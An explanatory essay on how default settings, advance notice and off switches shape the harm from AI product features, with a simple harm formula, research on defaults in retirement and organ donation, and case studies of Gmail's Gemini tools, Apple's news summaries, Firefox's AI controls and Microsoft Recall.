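# Default settings, advance notice and reversibility in the release of AI features

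## How defaults, notice and reversibility affect harm

Companies often release AI features inside products that people already use, such as an email service, a phone or a school's classroom software. The users did not choose the feature, and many first hear of it when it appears on their screens. By then the company has decided whether the feature starts on or off, whom to tell beforehand and how early, and how quickly it could withdraw the feature. These decisions strongly affect how many people encounter a fault and for how long, though they don't change the quality of the feature itself.

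A Gmail announcement by Google (2026) is an ordinary example. On November 10, 2026, the company extended two tools built on Gemini, its AI model, to all adult users of Google Workspace, the email and office software it provides to employers, schools and universities. One tool summarizes long email threads at the top of the thread, and the other drafts or rewrites an email from a short prompt. Both are on by default, but users can turn them off, and so can their organization's administrator. The rollout began on the day of the announcement, and Google allowed up to 15 days for the tools to reach everyone.

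Most people who got these tools will probably like them or ignore them. But if the summaries sometimes get a deadline wrong, the number of people who miss a deadline as a result depends on the error rate, and also on how many accounts have summaries running, whether anyone warned the users, and how long the summaries stay on after someone spots the problem.

### Defaults, controls and off switches

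A feature is *default-on*, or opt-out, when it is active unless someone switches it off, and *opt-in* when it is inactive until someone switches it on. With an *active choice*, there is no preset answer, and the person has to pick one before continuing. Apple moved from opt-in to default-on with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones, tablets and computers. According to Apple's release notes, quoted in MacTrast's *macOS Sequoia 15.3, iOS 18.3, and iPadOS 18.3 Updates* (2025), people setting up iOS 18.3 would get Apple Intelligence automatically, where previously they had to turn it on in the settings.

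The *default effect* is the difference in how many people end up with an option solely because it is preset. It can be very large. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analyzed an electricity-pricing trial in which over 90% of customers stayed on a new plan when the utility enrolled them automatically, while 20% joined when they had to sign up.

The same feature can have different defaults in different places. The new Gmail tools Google announced in November work only for people who have Gmail's "smart features" enabled. Smart features are off by default for organizations based in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan, and on by default everywhere else. So the new tools were on by default for a university in Ohio but, in effect, opt-in for one in Leeds.

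An *administrator control* is a setting that lets an institution turn a feature on or off for some or all of its accounts. These controls vary in strength. An administrator can choose the default for smart features, but any user can override it, whereas an administrator can disable the Gemini tools in Gmail outright.

The *notice period* is the time between telling affected people or institutions about a change and the change taking effect. For example, Microsoft's *Message center post structure updates may require admin script changes* (2026) announced a change to the headings in Microsoft's own notices. The company published the message on April 16, gave administrators until May 15 to act, and scheduled the change to start on May 16, so the notice period was 30 days.

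People use the name "kill switch" for two different controls. In the strict sense, a *kill switch* lets the provider disable a feature for everyone at once. A *user off switch* lets one person disable a feature for themselves. Mozilla's Firefox browser has a panel called AI Controls where people can turn off some or all of its AI features. Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), notes in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that the panel became known as the "Kill Switch". It is a user off switch, because it affects only the Firefox of the person who uses it.

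A user off switch works only for people who notice the feature, object to it and find the setting, and about 1% of Firefox users turned everything off. Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, found no single toggle for Gemini in Gmail and warned that disabling it also removes other features. The University of Michigan's *Google: Turn Off Smart Features* lists three settings that a user has to change. Turning off Gmail's smart features also stops the automatic sorting of mail into Primary, Social and Promotions, which has little to do with chatbots and which many people have relied on for years. A kill switch needs only one decision and covers people who have never opened a settings page, but users who dislike the feature cannot use it themselves.

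In a *staged rollout*, the provider releases a feature to a small share of users first, then to larger shares if nothing goes wrong. A *feature flag* is a setting that running software reads to turn a piece of code on or off without a new release. A *rollback* replaces a new version with the previous one. *Recall*, a term from product safety law, means a formal duty or decision to correct, replace or take back a product already in use. None of these can undo *residual harm*, which continues after the feature is off, such as images that other people have copied or decisions already made based on a wrong summary.

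### A simple model of harm

A short formula puts these pieces together:

H = N × s × r × T + L

H is the total number of harms. N is the number of accounts the feature reaches, and s is the share of those accounts where it is active. The rate r is the number of harms per active account per day. T is the number of days until the feature is off, and L is the residual harm.

heise online's *Google brings more AI to Gmail* reports that Gmail has 3 billion users, by Google's own count. If a feature ran on all those accounts and harmed one in ten million each day, it would cause 300 harms a day. A staged rollout keeps the number of users (N) small during the first days, when nobody yet knows the rate of harm (r). The default mostly determines the share of users who have the feature on (s), and off switches let users reduce that share. A kill switch or a rollback shortens the time the feature runs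 (T).

Reliability engineers have used a close relative of this formula for some time. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, describes how a Google Cloud team ranks the risks to a customer's service by expected yearly loss:

(time to detect + time to repair) × failures per year × percentage of users affected

The loss here is time out of service, which stops accumulating when the outage ends, so there is no counterpart to L. Brown also warns that the result is only as good as the estimates behind it, which often come from intuition, and recommends aiming for the right order of magnitude rather than precise values. That caution applies even more to r for an AI feature, because a wrong summary, unlike a server outage, does not usually set off an alarm.

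Splitting T into detection and repair is useful here, because repair seems to have been the slower half in the case of Apple's news summaries. In late 2024, Apple Intelligence was condensing groups of phone notifications into single lines. On November 21, one summary read "Netanyahu arrested", when the New York Times had reported an arrest warrant. A journalist pointed out the error on social media, though the BBC could not verify the screenshot. In December, another summary made it appear that BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple that same week. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, covered the error on December 14 and added an update on January 16, 2025 that Apple planned to disable the summaries.

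Brown defines detection as ending when the problem reaches someone able to fix it. That had happened by mid-December, so at least 33 days of T came after detection. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond to the complaint until January, and at first promised only an update to make the role of AI clearer. Even the fastest kill switch would have no effect during such a delay, because someone has to decide to use it. Apple also suspended the news summaries through a software update, starting with the test releases, so a phone presumably kept them until its owner installed the update.

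This example uses invented numbers. A feature reaches 10 million accounts and harms 1 in 10,000 active accounts each day, and L is zero. If the feature is on by default, 3% of people switch it off, so s is 97%. If it is opt-in, 10% switch it on.

| | Off after 3 days | Off after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Default-on (s = 97%) | 2,910 harms | 13,580 harms |
| Opt-in (s = 10%) | 300 harms | 1,400 harms |

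The opt-in feature does less than half as much harm in two weeks as the default-on feature does in three days. To limit the default-on version to 1,400 harms, the provider would have to notice the fault, decide to act and switch the feature off within about 35 hours, or within a little over seven hours to limit it to 300. Speed can therefore make up for a riskier default only if the provider acts very quickly, and Apple took more than a month to act.

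Although the formula adds residual harm, L, as a separate term, in practice L usually grows with the harms that came before it. If one harm in ten has a permanent effect, the default-on feature has caused 291 permanent harms by the end of day three, and turning it off won't undo them. The longer the typical harm lasts, the less a quick withdrawal helps compared with a low s at the start.

The formula also includes only harms. A feature's benefits scale with N and s in the same way, and an opt-in default withholds them from people who would have liked the feature but never found the setting. So the table alone does not justify making every feature opt-in.

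### Where notice enters

Notice affects harm in the formula indirectly, by giving an institution time to lower s or r before a feature launches. When Google split its releases into two tracks, Rapid and Scheduled, it described how administrators use that time (Google, 2011). Those on the Scheduled track could try a feature in a test domain, train support staff and tell their users what was coming. Switching the feature off for some or all accounts lowers s. Telling people to check a summary against the original email should lower r, since a warned reader is less likely to act on a mistake.

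Google normally starts web launches for Gmail and several other services at least a week later on the Scheduled track than on the Rapid track. In the November 2026 rollout, both tracks started on the day of the public announcement. Unless Google had written to administrators separately, the first institutions to get the tools had no notice. Because the rollout was gradual, others will have had up to two weeks, but Google did not say when each institution would get the tools.

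The notice an institution needs depends on how long it takes to decide. Suppose a university has 50,000 accounts and, at the same invented rates as before, just under 5 harms a day. It needs 10 days to consult its staff and choose a setting, and another day for the setting to reach every account (Google allows up to 24 hours for changes to smart features).

- With 30 days' notice the university can have the feature off before it arrives, and suffers no harms.
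- With 7 days' notice it is four days late, and suffers about 19.
- With no notice it is 11 days late, and suffers about 53.

So a notice period shorter than the decision time still does some good, but it cannot protect anyone on the first day.

All of this assumes that administrators have a control to use, and sometimes they don't. Google told administrators that they had no control for a non-AI feature that opens shared mailboxes on phones, although the feature followed their existing web settings. Proofread, an AI writing aid, seems to be a closer case. According to a third party's summary of a notice from Google, it was to arrive in February 2026 switched on, with an off switch for users but no control for administrators. Even with a year's notice, a university in that position could only send users a warning and instructions, which they might not follow.

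### Where the model is too simple

The model applies the same harm rate to every active account. But people who opt in to a feature probably want it, and may use it far more than people who merely left it on. The electricity trial gives a rough idea of the gap. Customers who stayed on the new plan only because it was the default cut their peak-hour use by about half as much as those who had signed up. If the same held for harms in the worked example, the 10% who would have opted in would face the full rate and the other 87% half of it. The default-on feature would then cause about 1,605 harms in three days instead of 2,910. That is still more than five times the opt-in figure of 300, compared with nearly ten times in the table. Electricity pricing is very different from email summaries, so the one-half is only a placeholder.

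An active feature may also go unused. Google's two Gmail tools have the same default, but people's exposure to them probably differs greatly. The summary appears automatically at the top of a long thread, so anyone who opens the thread is likely to see it. The drafting tool writes only when someone prompts it. For such a tool, s overstates how many people are at risk, and the default matters less than it seems to.

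Some harm falls on people who have no setting to change, which is a harder problem for the model. The false Mangione headline appeared under the BBC's name on other people's phones. The BBC said the summaries were optional at that point, which presumably limited the number of phones affected, but that option gave the BBC itself no say. When Apple withdrew the news summaries in iOS 18.3, it also let phone owners turn off the remaining summaries app by app, as *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 and macOS Sequoia 15.3* describes. The same update turned Apple Intelligence on by default, so s rose for the remaining features when the most criticized one was withdrawn.

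The news summaries came back in a test version of iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a set-up screen where people choose whether to enable them, with a warning in red that summarizing may change a headline's meaning. That is close to an active choice and a clear improvement for the phone's owner. But only the owner gets to choose. A publisher whose headline is summarized wrongly can report it to Apple, and how long the error lasts then depends on how fast Apple responds.

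## Experiments on defaults, and who turned off AI in Firefox

Economists and psychologists have measured the effect of defaults since around 2000, mostly on decisions about retirement saving and organ donation. Their results give a rough idea of how many people will keep an AI feature that is on by default, and why. They also help explain why only about 1% of Firefox users turned off all of the browser's AI features.

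### Retirement plans and organ donation

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account funded from an employee's pay and often by the employer as well. In a classic 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared people who joined a large company before and after it began enrolling new employees automatically. Employees were free to join or leave under both systems. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, a 2009 paper by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, summarized this study and two later ones, reporting that automatic enrollment can raise participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points. About three quarters of the participants also kept, at least at first, both the contribution rate and the investments the company had picked.

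That last result matters for software because a feature that is on by default usually has its own default settings. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from a digital rights group, warns that many AI tools collect data by default on how people use them. Someone who passively keeps the tool will probably keep the data collection too.

The best-known figures on defaults come from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 work on organ donation. In an online experiment, they asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors. The share was 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default and people had to answer. They also found that between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting donors in four European opt-in countries, compared with 86% to almost 100% in the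 European opt-out countries they studied.

In an opt-out country, those last percentages count everyone who has never thought about the question as consenting. Actual donations differed much less. After allowing for factors such as religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Their regression may not capture every relevant difference between countries. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the later evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health system that collects and transplants the organs.

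When the Netherlands set up a donor registry in 1998, it sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a population of 15.8 million, but the consent rate did not change. This is discouraging for any institution that plans to rely on a warning email.

### What happens when people have to answer

Carroll and colleagues studied a large financial firm that had unintentionally run an experiment on active choice. Until November 1997, the firm required new employees to state on a form, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join the 401(k). It then replaced the form with a phone number that employees had to call to enroll, which made non-enrollment the default. Three months after starting work, 69% of the employees who had to fill in the form were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to call. The second group took 30 months to reach 69%.

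Other changes in the same month complicate the comparison. The firm moved from paper to phone, and Carroll and colleagues had no data to separate the effect of that change from the effect of ending the required choice. The firm also added loans and new investment funds, but these made the plan more attractive to the later group and should have narrowed the gap. People who declined on the form had to wait until January for another chance, which may have hurried some of them into joining. That can't fully explain the gap, because it would then have closed within a year, and it was still 17 points after two years.

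The deadline does not seem to have made people careless, either. The savings rates they chose in the first weeks were, on average, similar to those people under the phone system reached after 30 months, and were no more spread out.

Active choice does require someone to make sure people answer. Only 5% of new employees failed to return the form, probably because it came in a packet with legally required paperwork and the personnel department followed up with those who were late. Requiring an answer is easier in software, since a set-up screen can block users from continuing until they choose.

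In both the donation experiment and the 401(k) study, far fewer people participated under an opt-in default than when they were asked directly. So a low opt-in rate is weak evidence that people don't want something. But most people favor organ donation and retirement saving in principle, and the same may not be true of an AI feature. If most people would decline the feature when asked, the participation rate with it on by default would overstate how many want it.

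### Why people keep the preset option

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. Changing a setting takes time and attention. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they may treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and losses tend to weigh more than equal gains.

All three could apply to an AI feature in an office or university. Turning off Gmail's smart features means finding several settings. Staff may assume that their IT department has vetted anything that appears in their email. And someone who switches off email summaries after a month gives up something they didn't have on the first day.

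Effort can't fully explain why defaults work. In Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, the default nearly doubled the number of donors even though changing the answer took one click. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) had two trained coders rate how strongly each of the three reasons was at work in 58 sets of results. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw an implied recommendation or a sense of ownership. The ratings for effort had no detectable relationship to the size of the effect.

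These findings do not show that a hard-to-find off switch is harmless. The ratings were rough, the result for ownership weakened under a stricter statistical test, and few of the studies varied the effort needed to opt out. Governments and companies vary that effort a great deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarized statement.

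The recommendation effect depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Telling people about a default, however, seems to weaken it only slightly. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on judgment and self-control, reports that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favors, not on whether they are told about it. If that holds for software, a company could announce a default prominently and most people might still keep it.

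### How large the effect is, and how sure anyone can be

Across the 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average effect of *d* = 0.68. *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For yes-or-no choices, people ended up with an option about 27 percentage points more often when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in.

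The results varied widely around the average. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Only about 2% of this variation was due to sampling error, and the rest reflected real differences between the studies. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on others, and apparently smaller effects on environmental choices.

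Whether a cautious default or a quick withdrawal protects more people can depend on how much the default changes the share of people with the feature active. In the first section's worked example, that share was 97% when the feature was on by default and 10% when it was opt-in, and the cautious default did more good. Suppose instead that the shares are 60% and 33%. The default-on version then causes 1,800 harms in three days and the opt-in version causes 4,620 in two weeks, so the quick withdrawal protects more people.

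The gap for software is probably well above 27 points. Participants in an experiment usually see the question, while someone whose email program has just updated may never learn that a setting exists. Software features are also mostly consumer choices. The electricity trial, where customers could easily ignore the utility's offer, had a gap of about 70 points. But this estimate is a judgment from a few examples, and Jachimowicz and colleagues found no reliable difference between field and laboratory experiments.

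A bigger doubt is whether the research as a whole overstates the effect of *nudges*, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Mertens et al. (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of *d* = 0.43, along with moderate publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than disappointing ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the bias severe. Their corrected average was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

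The correction left more of an effect in the category that includes defaults, which covers changes to how options are arranged. The average effect in that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure was 0.23. Nudges that inform or remind people had an average effect of about zero under both methods.

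Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrected averages depend on assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published effects are positive, and most are small, with a long tail of large ones. If the curve's center is near zero, there should be about as many negative effects as positive ones, which implies that researchers found the missing negative effects and never published them. But the published record would look the same if most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire, and the data alone cannot show which account is right. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the true effects that are positive average about 0.26.

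Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless. One example is the largest effect in the pool, a *d* of 3.08, which comes from a cafeteria where people ate more when the staff served larger portions. So many customers finished their plates that the scores varied very little, and dividing by that tiny spread inflated the result. According to Replication Index, *d* was a more ordinary 0.8 for the calories in the whole meal.

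An average that mixes portion sizes with pension forms is of little use to someone deciding how to release a feature, whether it is 0.43 or 0.04. The 401(k) findings rest on company records of thousands of real decisions, and the 28-point difference is clear without a pooled average. Publication bias is still a reason for caution about defaults in general. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for it and found, if anything, that large effects were missing from the literature. But they used an older method than Maier and colleagues did, and they warned that such tests are unreliable when studies vary this much.

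### From the setting to the outcome

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) have since corrected earlier retirement research in *Smaller than We Thought?* by following automatic savings over the longer run. Employees often leave a company before they are entitled to all of its matching contributions, and many withdraw much of their balance when they go. Where companies raise contribution rates each year by default, many employees opt out of the increases.

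The effect on saving shrinks accordingly. In a posted abstract, two of the economists, Laibson and Beshears (2024), put the long-run gain from automatic enrollment at 0.6% of income. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* covers companies that introduced automatic enrollment and yearly increases together. It reports that the gap in saving between employees hired before and after the change fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% when the calculation used people's actual behavior.

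Only 39% of the employees who had the yearly increases by default went through with the first one, and more opted out later. So people do leave a default in large numbers when it visibly reduces their pay. Most faults in AI features, such as a wrong summary, are much less visible.

In organ donation, electricity and retirement saving, the default changed people's recorded status far more than it changed the final result, because other decisions came in between. A family can refuse a donation, and an employee can cash out a pension. Whether the same is true of an AI feature depends on how many decisions come between the setting and the harm. With a drafting tool there are at least two, since someone has to ask for the draft and then send it. A tool that collects data in the background needs no further decision, so the default has its full effect.

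### What the Firefox switch covers

Mozilla announced AI controls in early February 2026, after users objected to its plans to bring more AI into Firefox. According to the announcement, quoted in FlowingData's *Firefox will provide option to turn off AI features* (2026), the controls would arrive in Firefox 148 for desktop on February 24 as "a single place to block current and future generative AI features".

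Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* lists what the panel covers: website translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews and a chatbot in the sidebar. The panel does not cover older machine learning that ranks or classifies things. The main switch blocks translation, although Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, describes it as machine learning rather than generative AI. Someone who wants to turn off only the chatbot therefore has a reason to use the individual settings instead.

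The most useful part of the design is its coverage of future features. One decision turns them off by default, so a person who dislikes AI doesn't have to notice each new feature and turn it off, as they would with an ordinary off switch. According to Malwarebytes, a security company, the switch also hides pop-ups that advertise the features, and the choice survives updates.

Few people have used these controls. In August 2026 Enzor-DeMeo wrote that in the months after the launch about 1% of users had turned AI off completely and 3% had turned off specific features, more often the ones that felt close to generative AI. It is unclear which users were counted. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the same percentages in June as covering both phones and computers, although the February announcement was about the desktop browser. The percentages could also be shares of everyone who has Firefox installed,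 of daily users, or of some other group.

### Satisfaction, inertia or ignorance

The Next Web offered two explanations for the low numbers. Either the people who had demanded the switch did not follow through, or they found features such as translation worth keeping. A third possibility is that most users don't know the switch exists.

The figures fit all three. The share of people who turn AI off is the product of three other shares: those who know about the switch, those among them who would rather not have the features, and those among the unwilling who get around to acting. These invented combinations all give 1%:

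| | Know about the switch | Would prefer AI off | Act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Inertia | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| Ignorance | 5% | 20% | 100% |

Some evidence favors satisfaction. People who opened the panel could block everything with one click, but about three times as many turned off only particular features as blocked everything. This suggests that they had opinions about individual tools and valued some of them. Their choices don't show what the 96% who changed nothing thought, though, and Enzor-DeMeo thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that people love AI. He cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But people can distrust the companies and still like a translation button, so the survey doesn't rule satisfaction out.

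Research on defaults gives reason to expect inertia. A single switch removes most of the effort of opting out, but the default still had a large effect in the one-click donation experiment. Inertia should also be strongest where the annoyance is mild, and an unused chatbot in a sidebar is easy to ignore. The employees who had to phone to join their 401(k) were still catching up two years later, so a count of opt-outs taken a few months after launch may be too low.

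Ignorance is harder to judge. The panel is in the settings, which many people never open. But Firefox has just over 2% of the world's browser users, according to PhoneArena's *Firefox is getting an upgrade you'll definitely wish your default browser had*, and most of them presumably went out of their way to install it. They probably know more about browser settings than the average Chrome user, so ignorance is a weaker explanation for Firefox than it would be for Gmail, and the 1% may not apply to other products. Some of the people who most disliked AI may also have left Firefox before the switch arrived, and the count would not include them.

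Mozilla could separate the three with a fairly simple experiment. It would randomly divide users into three groups, leave the first alone, use a short message to tell the second where the switch is, and ask the third to choose on a screen with nothing preselected.

| If the main cause is | A message about the switch | A required choice |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Few turn AI off | Few turn AI off |
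| Inertia | Few turn AI off | Many turn AI off |
| Ignorance | Many turn AI off | Many turn AI off |

The answer would likely be a mixture, and the wording of the screen would matter, since people might read a recommendation into it. Data that is easier to collect would also help. Mozilla could publish the share of people who opened the AI panel and then blocked something, which would mostly rule out not knowing about the controls as an explanation. It could also report how many of the 96% use any of the features, since someone who has never used the chatbot has neither accepted nor rejected it.

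None of this would measure the default effect, because Firefox has the features on by default. To measure it, Mozilla would also have to give some new users a browser with the features off and see how many turned them on.

If 96% of people leave a feature on, 96% are exposed when it goes wrong, whether they like it or have never heard of it. An off switch does little to protect users from a fault that nobody knew about when they made their choice. Firefox's switch is about as simple as such a control can be, so a company that plans to rely on one should expect it to lower exposure by a few percent.

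Microsoft has since taken a similar step with Teams, its program for workplace chat and meetings. In July 2026, *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt* (Moore, 2026) reported that Teams users would be able to turn off three AI functions: Copilot, Facilitator and Recap. An off switch is a smaller concession than making a feature off by default, as Microsoft did with Recall, a different tool, before its release. If Teams users behave like Firefox users, most will leave the functions on. They may behave differently, because an unwanted assistant is harder to ignore in a work meeting than in a browser sidebar.

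### The case for default-on

Inertia can leave people with default-on features they don't want, but it also keeps them from using helpful opt-in ones. The people who most need protection may be the least likely to look for it. Email providers filter spam by default, and few people would want them to stop.

Some features benefit people who don't control the setting. Firefox can suggest a text description for an image that someone adds to a PDF, and software for blind readers can then read the description aloud. If this feature were opt-in, blind readers would depend on the people editing PDFs to turn it on, even though those people wouldn't benefit from it themselves.

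The choice of default makes no difference to people who would change the setting either way. It matters only for those who keep whatever they get. If a share m of the N accounts belongs to such passive people, the daily advantage of default-on over opt-in is roughly:

N × m × (b − c − e)

Here b is the average benefit to a passive person, c is the average harm to that person, and e is the average harm to others from that person having the feature on. For a feature like the image descriptions, e is negative because other people gain. The default effect, m, determines how much the choice of default matters. Which default is better depends on whether the part in parentheses is positive.

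Suppose a feature saves each passive person one minute a day and makes one serious mistake per 10,000 days of use. Counting only effects on the user, default-on is better as long as the average mistake does less harm than losing 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. That limit is far above the harm of a missed meeting but far below that of a lost job. On these numbers, most conveniences with occasional small errors should be on by default.

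There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. Passive people probably gain less than volunteers, just as they responded less in the electricity trial, so a company that estimates b from enthusiastic early users will set it too high. The sum also lets a small convenience for millions outweigh a serious injury to someone who never used the product, a trade many people would reject.

The third reason is that nobody knows c at launch. If mistakes are easy to undo, as when a tool files an email under the wrong tab, a company can reasonably turn the feature on and correct it as complaints come in. If mistakes are permanent, it makes more sense to start with opt-in and learn from the volunteers. In the first section's worked example, the opt-in version would cause about 100 harms on the first day, which is enough to notice if people can recognize and report them. In the example of the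 one-minute saving, each passive person loses half an hour during a month of opt-in testing. That loss is small compared with permanent harm on a large scale, but it is greater if the feature protects people from something serious.

It also matters who sets the default. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a default works best when most people would want the same thing and the planner knows better than they do what it is. Active choice is better when people's needs differ widely and they tend to procrastinate. But the planner in the model cares only about the people choosing. A software company may also want high usage figures to show its investors, so its default is a less reliable guide to what is good for users. An employer or university may come closer to the model's planner, and a school deciding for children has the same task, with more responsibility.

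People differ widely in what they want from AI, which by this reasoning favors asking them. But a ten-second question put to 10 million people takes up almost 28,000 hours of their time, and a browser with a dozen AI features can't reasonably ask about each one. Interrupting people seems justified for a tool that reads private messages, but excessive for one that suggests names for groups of tabs. Some people also have no answer. When Virginia began requiring people to state whether they would donate their organs, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. A company that uses active choice still has to decide what happens to people who don't choose. The financial firm with the 401(k) form didn't enroll the 5% who never returned it, though it didn't advertise this rule.

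## Microsoft Recall and its change to opt-in before release

Microsoft made Recall, an AI feature for Windows, opt-in before any customer had it. Recall saves pictures of a computer's screen so that the owner can later search for things that appeared there. Microsoft also rebuilt the feature's security before releasing it, so it is hard to tell how much the new default achieved by itself.

### What Recall does

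Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with a chip for running AI on the device. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Recall periodically takes snapshots of the screen and analyzes them with AI that runs on the computer. The owner can look for something they saw earlier by scrolling back through a timeline or typing a description of it. Recall stores the snapshots on the computer and does not send them to Microsoft.

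A security fault in Recall could expose months of private messages, medical results and bank statements at once, whereas a wrong email summary affects only one email. Recall deletes old snapshots only when it has used up its storage allowance, unless someone sets a time limit. Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, a guide for administrators, lists the standard allowance as 25 GB on a computer with a 256 GB drive and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more.

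The possible harm therefore grows faster than in the first section's formula, where doubling the days doubled the harm. If there is a small chance p each day that someone steals the snapshots, the expected loss over T days is roughly p × T²/2 days of history, because a thief on day 100 gets 100 days of history. Until the storage fills up, running Recall for twice as long quadruples the expected loss. Pausing Recall stops new snapshots but does not recover copies already stolen.

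### From announcement to release

Researchers who tried an early version of Recall found that it kept a large unencrypted database of everything people did on their computers, and that this database was very easy to steal, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024). ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that Recall also saved credit card and social security numbers.

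Microsoft had planned to release Recall on June 18 and, according to TechPowerUp, to have it on by default. On June 7, it announced that Recall would stay off unless people turned it on while setting up their computer. They would also have to use Windows Hello, which checks a person's face, fingerprint or PIN, to turn Recall on or view their snapshots. Microsoft said it had also encrypted the search index, which implies that the index had not been encrypted before.

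Six days later Microsoft postponed the release and said Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, "in the coming weeks". Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall feature for Copilot+ PCs won't start public testing until* reported that in August the company delayed the test to October. The first volunteers received Recall on November 22, and Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) records that those with AMD and Intel computers followed on December 6.

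Microsoft announced Recall's general release on April 25, 2025, in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), 311 days after the original release date, although it still labeled Recall a preview. Verdict reported a controlled rollout over the following month, so not everyone received it at once.

Microsoft announced Recall 29 days before its planned release, which in effect gave the public a notice period. In less than three weeks, outside researchers found the faults and persuaded Microsoft to act. If the company had released Recall on the day it was announced, they would have found the same faults when it was already on customers' computers. Apple's news summaries, by contrast, were already on people's phones when the BBC complained.

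Stopping early made people who would have liked Recall wait ten months for it, and Microsoft's reputation still suffered. More than two years later, the news site Windows Central still blamed the episode for tarnishing the Copilot+ PC brand, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026).

### What the default changed and what the redesign changed

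The new default determined which computers would have snapshots. It is somewhere between opt-in and active choice, because Microsoft asks people during set-up whether they want Recall but treats no answer as a no. Asking will probably lead more people to accept than leaving them to find the setting themselves, as it did with the 401(k) form.

The redesign made it harder for anyone but the user to get at the snapshots. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), Windows encrypts each snapshot with a separate key and processes the snapshots in an isolated part of memory that even administrator accounts can't read. Access expires after a while, and the user has to sign in again. A filter, on by default, tries to keep passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers out of the snapshots. Users can also remove Recall entirely.

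One change in the redesigned Recall is that people have to register a face or fingerprint to use it. This keeps intruders out, but it also adds a step to opting in, so it probably reduces how many people use Recall.

An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to separate the two effects. Suppose there are a million computers, and Recall is active on 90% of them if it is on by default and on 10% if it is opt-in. Each year thieves get the snapshots from 1 in 10,000 active computers under the original design, and from 1 in 100,000 under the new one. The number of thefts a year would be:

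| | On by default | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 90 | 10 |
| New design | 9 | 1 |

Moving from the version Microsoft planned (top left) to the one it released (bottom right) avoids 89 thefts. Changing the default would prevent 80 of them if it came before the redesign, but only 8 if it came after. So even someone who knew all four numbers could not say what share of the improvement was due to the default. In reality, nobody has observed the other three versions among ordinary customers, and Microsoft does not seem to have published how many people turned Recall on.

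The opt-in default protects users who leave Recall off even if the redesign fails, because their computers have no snapshots to steal. This matters because there has been little independent evidence about the redesign. When Recall returned in April 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows*, found that the security and set-up process had improved, but said that nobody had published research on Recall in almost a year and that news articles were just repeating Microsoft's claims. In September 2026, The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reported that a researcher had got around the new protections too, though Microsoft says the feature is working as designed.

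An opt-in default doesn't protect people who choose to turn Recall on. If Microsoft had made the original version opt-in and changed nothing else, those users would have had their whole history stored in a poorly protected database. People who opt in to a risky feature need good security as much as anyone, and they may assume that a company wouldn't offer them something unsafe.

### Recall since its release

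In early 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft thought the current version of Recall had failed and was looking for ways to rework it, perhaps under another name. The sources did not explain in what way it had failed. If the problem was low use, the opt-in default and a year of bad publicity probably both contributed. Low use would not show that the default was a mistake, since many people may not want a record of their screen.

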